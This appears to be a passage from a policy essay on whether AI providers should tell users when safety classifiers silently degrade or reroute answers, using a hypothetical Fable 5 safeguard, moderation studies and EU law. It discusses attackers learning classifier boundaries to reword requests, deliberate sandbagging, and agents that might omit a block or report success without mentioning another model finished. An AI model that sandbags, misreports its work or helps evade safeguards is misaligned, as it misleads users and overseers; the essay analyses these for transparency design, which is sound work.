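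The table leaves out people who were never flagged but worry that they were. If they worry about 3% of requests, as thezvi imagines, and each worry leads to one minute of extra checking, that adds 500 hours per million requests. Silence is then worse than visible fallback even when each silent mistake wastes only half an hour. If people worry about only 0.3% of requests, the checking adds 50 hours and silence can still be better. The answer depends on the real share, which nobody has measured.

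Silent mistakes do more harm in long agent tasks, because later steps build on earlier results. Suppose a degraded agent misreads the port scan in the login session and reports that the authentication service isn't running. It might then spend 20 steps reinstalling a working service and overwriting its settings. The developer would have to undo those changes and then find the original fault. An announced stop at step 23 would have delayed her, but she would have known that the work was unfinished.

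One blocked request in a subagent can also halt the whole session above it, according to the write-up of the 120-question test. This is a good argument for fallback, or for a harness that handles blocks properly, but neither requires hiding the intervention from the user.

### What other fields have found

Social platforms have hidden interventions from their users for years, but users seem to try to detect them anyway. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2022 survey on how users concluded that a platform had shadow-banned them. Most often, they noticed a drop in engagement (44%) or checked from a second account (42%). Some TikTok creators who suspect a penalty also change what they post to test for it and evade it.

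This applies only partly to AI models. Their users have no running measure, like the view counts on a creator's posts, that would reveal a decline. But they can send a model the same request many times, which makes deliberate testing easier.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) provides better evidence. It studied 412 million Facebook comments and estimated the effects of automated moderation from the score thresholds that triggered it. In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking. Hiding one had small effects that were not statistically significant. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) points out that Facebook notified people when it deleted their comments. The notice may explain the difference, but deletion also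 changed the behaviour of other people in the thread, so the Facebook study can't isolate the effect of the notice.

Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 people in each. For half of the participants in the second trial, the platform hid posts and comments that a classifier scored as toxic. Those people saw 95% fewer offensive posts, but they visited and posted about as much as before, and the amount of offensive content they wrote did not fall. The trial measured the people whose feeds changed, not those whose posts were hidden, so it doesn't show how people respond to a hidden penalty. It does show that a silent filter can effectively block the content it targets, and silently degrading an AI's answers might likewise be effective at withholding dangerous help.

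Researchers have compared Reddit removals with and without an explanation. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million posts to examine how explanations related to what users did next. According to *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024), research on Reddit shows that meaningful explanations make future removals less likely. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed users and found that those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. Moderators choose which removals to explain, so the explanations may not have caused all of these differences.

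These results are encouraging for the 60 people in the example, most of whom would presumably avoid triggering the classifier if they knew what had set it off. The same finding is worrying when the users are attackers, because fewer removals can mean that people have learned to get around the rules rather than follow them, and a provider worried about weapons can't treat those outcomes as equal.

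Research on lending examines secrecy about the rule itself. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, model a bank that keeps its scoring rule private. Applicants guess the rule from other people's results and adjust their applications to fit. The "price of opacity" is the increase in the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, g, and not to the real rule, f:

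price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

If the price of opacity is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule. Suppose it approves scores of 700 or more, and applicants can raise their scores by up to 50 points. The bank allows for this and expects good applicants who start at 650 to reach 700. If applicants wrongly believe the threshold is 695, they stop at 695, and the bank rejects everyone who started between 650 and 699.

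In experiments on real loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that keeping a classifier's rule secret could greatly increase its errors and disproportionately harm people with few social connections. Secrecy can also reduce errors, for example if most of the applicants rejected as a result would have failed to repay.

Engineers who reword harmless requests to avoid a classifier resemble these applicants. But the bank hides only its rule, and applicants still learn whether it approved them. Fraud screening usually works the same way, since a customer can see that a card payment failed even if the bank won't explain why. Silent degradation also hides the outcome, which makes the rule much harder for both attackers and honest users to learn. The lending model therefore applies better to notices without a reason than to silent interventions. As a compromise, an AI provider could do what the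 bank does and tell the user that a safeguard intervened, but withhold the details.

### Where silence is easier to defend

Suppose a provider learns that someone has found a way to get help with a dangerous pathogen, and that a robust visible classifier will take two weeks to build. Silently weakening a narrow set of answers for those two weeks is defensible, because the possible harm is severe enough to outweigh many hours of legitimate users' wasted time, and even a short delay to the attacker is useful. An outside body could review a sample of the flagged requests and confirm that the measure ended on time. Such a review is practical, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested Fable 5's visible cyber safeguards. Afterwards, the provider could notify the people it had flagged by mistake.

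Even then, it should first consider measures that don't mislead anyone. thezvi suggests cutting off people's access to the model, banning accounts or limiting access to an approved list.

Fable 5's hidden safeguard met only one of these conditions: Anthropic expected it to be narrow. The published description included no end date or mention of outside review, and the company was unsure how severe the risk was.

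The case for silence was even weaker for ChatGPT's router. It reacted to ordinary emotional remarks, and a grieving user isn't trying to find out what triggers it, so secrecy protected little. OpenAI has a stronger reason not to notify the owners of websites on its block list, because the owner of a malicious site could move it to a new address. But that owner can already find out by asking an agent to open the site, while an honest publisher may lose visitors for months without thinking to check.

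## What is lost when users are not told, and what should a notice say?

A provider that hides an intervention from attackers also hides it from everyone else. Other people need that information to decide how far to trust an answer, compare models, hold the provider to its promises and get mistakes corrected.

### Relying on the answer

People usually assume that an AI model is working at its full ability, and they decide how much to check on that basis. An engineer might test every part of a training system that a weak model designed, but only spot-check one from the strongest model on sale. If the provider has quietly weakened the strong model, she checks too little. With an agent, she may look only at the finished work and never see the weak step it depends on.

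A defender of silence could answer that a general disclosure is enough. Anthropic's original system card did warn readers that Fable 5 would be less effective at frontier AI development, so people doing that work could allow for it. But a general warning says little about any one answer. Suppose that 10% of ordinary answers and 40% of degraded ones are bad, and that the safeguard affects 30% of the engineer's requests. When she gets a bad answer, the chance that the safeguard had degraded it is:

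(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 63%

She has good reason to suspect the safeguard, but more than a third of the time she would be blaming it for an ordinary mistake. For a user whose requests are affected at the average rate of 0.03%, which Anthropic gave in the passage Willison quotes, the same calculation puts the chance that the safeguard is to blame for a given mistake at about 0.1%. That user can sensibly ignore the warning, but will then also ignore it on the rare occasion when it applies. With a notice on each affected answer, neither user would have to guess.

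### Measuring the model

Many customers choose a model by its scores on independent tests. Fable 5's scores were harder to interpret, even when fallback was visible, because one score could mix the work of two models. On launch day, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index. It described the tested system as having "Opus 4.8 as fallback model" and reported that fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks. By July, it listed the model as "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)". Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* includes the words "Default Fallback" in Fable 5.1's name.

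The label matters most in subjects where the classifiers fire often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that another evaluator, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that counted Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall score hardly changed (75.14% versus 74.92%), but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second. The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5's classifiers flagged them, so about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score came from Opus 4.8.

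Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, shows the extra work this creates. Claude Code recorded each switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two groups of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic had silently degraded the answers, the logs would not have shown it. Suppose Fable 5 solves 60% of a set of AI-development tasks at full strength and 45% when degraded, and the safeguard affects half of them. The evaluator would report 52.5% as the model's score. A rival that solves 55% would look better than Fable 5, although it is worse than Fable 5 at full strength. A safety researcher using the test to estimate how much the model could speed up AI development would underestimate the danger.

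Customers can't buy the unrestricted model, so a blended score is arguably the one they need. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* makes a similar point but warns that Anthropic can change the score at any time by retuning the classifiers. But evaluators can label a score as blended, or repeat the test after a change, only if they can see the switches.

### Claude's constitution and the systems around Claude

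Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document describing how it should behave. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi quotes its rule that Claude should either help with a task it takes on "to the best of its ability" or make clear where it is failing to do so. Claude should not be "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. thezvi considers this a good rule for people as well. Claude can follow it by making clear that it is holding back, without explaining why.

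A writer on Anthropic's alignment research blog gives an everyday example of sandbagging. When asked for more raisins, the writer claimed that there were none left instead of refusing. A visible block is like a refusal, while silent degradation is closer to the writer's claim because it leads the user to think that the model can't do any better.

Whether Fable 5's hidden safeguard broke the constitution depends partly on how it worked. The system card named three possible methods:

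- If the service had added an instruction to hold back, Claude would have read it. To follow the constitution, Claude would then have had to tell the user, which would have defeated the purpose.
- If the service had used a steering vector, Claude might not have known that anything had weakened its answer. The model would not have been deceiving anyone, but the company would still have left the user with a false impression.
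- If the service had applied extra weights trained to do worse, one could argue that a different model was answering.

Anthropic writes that the constitution covers its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Fable 5 was on general sale, so the exception for specialised models is a weak defence.

The constitution could still be read literally as governing Claude and not the systems Anthropic puts around it, and Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that this is the problem. Anthropic trained Claude towards one standard, but the deployed system plausibly steered it the other way, so a promise about training can't guarantee what users get. Forethought is more worried about what other companies or governments might do with the same technique. A classifier could make an honest model less honest on a sensitive question, or make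 an impartial one favour a particular government. The change could apply to one political party or even one person, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

Forethought therefore wants companies to take guarantees about inference, the stage at which a trained model produces answers, as seriously as their rules for training. It proposes two voluntary measures:

1. A company would pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. It would also have to disclose any such interventions prominently. Employees who found a breach could reasonably blow the whistle.
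2. A company would apply its rules for the model to the whole deployed system, or publish a separate "system spec" that describes how the system behaves.

Forethought expects outside verification to replace these promises eventually, and admits that until then they offer rather weak protection.

The pledge also may not require a company to tell users when a safeguard fires. Anthropic did disclose its hidden safeguard, so under Forethought's proposal the fault would be that the disclosure was too obscure. A company that put the same warning on its home page might keep the pledge and still leave the engineer to guess which answers to distrust. A stronger pledge would promise a notice each time the safeguard fires.

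Anthropic told the truth about its policy before anyone asked, which was much better than running a secret programme. But each degraded answer would still have misled the person who read it.

### Appealing a mistake

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. In October 2023, X's automated system wrongly flagged a post by Danny Mekić, a Dutch privacy expert, as possible child sexual exploitation material. He had been criticising an EU plan to scan private chats for such material. X stopped showing his account in search suggestions and did not tell him. He found out because other users had trouble finding him. Three months later, X's representative confirmed that the post had broken no rules. An AI user is unlikely to find out this way, because nobody else sees a private session.

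The small number of people affected is a weak argument against notices. If very few people are affected, notices would take little effort to send and would bother very few people. An engineer who loses a week's work is also no better off because most other customers lost none.

A better reply is that people who break a provider's terms have a weaker claim to be told. They do have a weaker claim to the provider's help, but a notice doesn't give them that help, and a classifier's flag doesn't prove that they broke the terms. Until someone checks, the provider can't tell violators from people flagged by mistake, and an appeal is one of the few ways to find out.

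OpenAI's commitment to tell users about enforcement is limited. In *Transparency & content moderation*, it writes that it "may notify" them, with details and reasons, and it gives an address for appeals.

### What the law requires

EU law goes further for some services. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a hosting service to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts them because it considers their content illegal or contrary to its terms. The duty covers hiding content and suspending a service "in whole or in part". The statement must include the facts the company relied on, any use of automation and the user's options for redress, and the company must provide it by the date the restriction starts.

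The exceptions are narrow. They cover users whose contact details the company doesn't have, deceptive bulk advertising and orders from public authorities. People who have broken the terms are among those the rule is meant for, and there is no general exception for them.

Whether Article 17 applies to AI assistants is unsettled. The Act defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by a user at that user's request. According to Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, Hacker and colleagues argue that generative models fall outside this definition because the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT also stores the custom versions of ChatGPT that users build and share, as well as users' prompts, which they rely on when they return to old conversations. This reply is strong for the custom versions, which users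 deliberately save, but weaker for a single prompt, because a user who asks a question is mainly requesting an answer rather than storage.

Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, Article 17 would not cover every silent intervention. The safety router reacted to emotional messages, which are neither illegal nor against OpenAI's terms. Fable 5's hidden safeguard fits better, because Anthropic justified it partly by its terms of service, but a court would still have to decide whether a deliberately weaker answer suspends the service "in part". OpenAI seems to read "suspension" broadly, though its reading doesn't bind a court. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services covered and explains that the company counts even warnings to users as suspensions of service.

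On August 31, 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function and leaves the status of ordinary chat open. They also expect that OpenAI will have to assess how its choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. That assessment could help the owner of a website that OpenAI's agents refuse to open.

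In Mekić's small-claims case against X over a shadow ban, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that the company's messages to him fell short of what Article 17 requires. X argued that explaining every such measure would be disproportionate because it handles so many posts. The judge replied that X could not use its size as an excuse, and that the Act expects more of large platforms. The judge found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to declare this formally, because Mekić by then knew the reasons for the ban and had claimed no harm from the breach. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) nevertheless summarises the result as a formal declaration. The $1.87 Mekić won was a partial refund of his subscription for breach of contract.

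Techdirt, a technology blog, argues that Article 17 has effectively outlawed a tool that platforms used against trolls. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, accepts that explanations could help spammers and cybercriminals but considers this worry mostly theoretical so far, because major platforms often fail to comply. He thinks proving a case is a bigger problem. Anyone can search for a missing account, but showing that a platform has quietly ranked someone's posts lower is much harder. A user who suspects a degraded AI answer would face the same difficulty.

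Consumer law may matter more for AI subscriptions, since it applies whether or not the service is a host. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features "with or without notice", and the court held that these terms were unfair to consumers. An AI company that relied on a similar clause to weaken a paid model could face the same objection. Directive 2005/29/EC, the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, also prohibits traders from misleading consumers by leaving out information they need to decide what to buy. A subscriber who pays extra for the strongest model could argue that they needed to know the model was being weakened. These rules protect people acting outside their trade or profession, so they would help a hobbyist but probably not a developer repairing her company's login page.

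### Forms of notice

Providers can choose how much to reveal, when, and to whom.

| Notice | What the user can do with it | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The fact only | Check the answer, try another model, report a mistake | Confirmation that this request triggered a safeguard |
| The fact and a category | Work out the likely cause, apply for the right access programme | Little more, unless the request touches several subjects |
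| A full reason | Remove the trigger, write a specific appeal | A guide to rewording the request |
| A delayed notice | Correct finished work | The same information, but too late for quick trial and error |
| To the developer or administrator only | Nothing, unless the developer passes it on | Everything, if the attacker is the developer |
| To the agent only | Whatever the agent chooses to report | Automatic retries, if the agent rewords the request |

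Users get most of the benefit of a notice from learning only that a classifier intervened. An engineer then knows which answer to check, an evaluator can label a score, and the disclosure satisfies the rule in Claude's constitution. Attackers also get most of what a notice can give them, because every intervention they can see helps them locate the classifier's boundary.

Adding a category to the notice reveals little more to someone misusing the system, since a person who asks for malware and gets a "cyber" notice already knew the subject of the request. The category helps an innocent user much more, especially in an agent session, where the trigger may be a file that the user never read. Naming the model that took over is similarly useful and reveals nothing about the classifier.

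A full reason is the most useful for an appeal, and Article 17 requires one where it applies. It is also the riskiest to give, because an attacker who knows which sentence triggered the classifier can rewrite it. As a compromise, the provider could give full reasons only to people in a trusted-access programme, whose identity and purpose it has already checked.

Delaying the notice slows an attacker who has to learn from one attempt before making the next. With a one-day delay, ten rounds of trial and error take ten days. But an attacker with many accounts could send hundreds of versions at once and see all the results a day later. An honest user can tolerate a day's delay if she is drafting a paper, but not if her agent has been changing a live database. Delayed notices are therefore best used only as a short emergency measure, when the alternative is no notice at all.

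Developers need to be notified because only they can fix the software around the model, but OpenAI's alerts about misaligned agents show the limits of such notices. Each alert contains only an ID, which the developer's software has to use to look up the details. The reason can be missing, including for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, and OpenAI warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history. An accountant using an agent that her firm bought from another company depends on that company to pass the message on.

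The agent also needs some information about the block, or it may repeat the action. The harness should still tell the user directly, because the agent can leave the block out of its final report.

It is usually best to tell the user immediately that a safeguard intervened, which category it belongs to and which model is now answering. The harness should receive the same facts in machine-readable form, attached to the answer, so that evaluators don't have to search a log for them.

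### Checks that don't rely on the provider's word

A provider that promises notices could still fail to send them, and users wouldn't know. An auditor could try to catch this by testing the service from outside, but rare interventions are hard to find that way. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, an auditor needs a random sample of about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. The auditor would then have to recognise the affected answer, which would be only slightly weaker than normal.

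Inspecting the system from inside is far easier. An auditor with access could list every classifier and what happens when it fires, then compare the record of interventions with the record of notices. If 300 randomly chosen interventions all had a matching notice, the share of all interventions without one would probably be below 1%. The auditor would also need to examine the software that runs between the user and the model, in case some interventions leave no record.

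The Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of the largest platforms and search engines. Each company pays for its own audit, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. These audits check compliance with the Act, so they would test an AI company's notices only where the Act requires them. Approved researchers can also request data to study systemic risks, which will include risks from ChatGPT's search function.

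Published trigger rates are another check. The Act requires providers of the services it covers, apart from small firms, to report each year on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Companies produce these figures themselves, but outsiders can compare them with their own experience when interventions are visible. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions, and Artificial Analysis recorded them in about 8% of tasks in its tests. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. The units differ, so the figures don't contradict each other, but nobody could have made even this rough comparison if the safeguard had been hidden.

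Users can also demand their own records. Mekić asked X for the personal data it held on him, and NL Times reports that in April 2026, two and a half years after the shadow ban, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld his right to see it. A similar request might reveal that an AI company had flagged someone's sessions, but it is far too slow for someone deciding today whether to trust an answer.

### A notice for the login session

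Suppose the classifier fires at step 26 of the login repair, as the agent starts its second port scan, and Opus 4.8 takes over. The agent has already changed a configuration file and opened a database transaction.

If the developer learns only that a safeguard intervened, she knows to check the work from step 26 onward, but she may think the database change triggered it. Including the category "cyber" would point her to the scan. A full reason might add that the old penetration-test report the agent opened at step 5 had contributed, so she could move it out of the project folder. If the notice arrives a day late, she may already have told her colleagues that logins work.

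A notice to the developer alone is enough while only she uses the agent. If she later shares it with the support team through an internal web page, the team will learn about a block only if she has programmed the page to show it. If only the agent is notified, it might confirm the port from the service's log, which is a good alternative to scanning, but it might then report success without mentioning that another model had finished the job.

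The provider could tell the developer: "A cybersecurity safeguard stopped a network scan at step 26. Claude Opus 4.8 is continuing the task." It can't reliably add what has changed on her server, because the harness keeps that record. The harness should add that the agent has edited one file and left a transaction open, and include a link for reporting a mistake. An attacker couldn't learn from either message how to reword the scan. The developer can check the file and the transaction first, then report the block if she thinks it was wrong.
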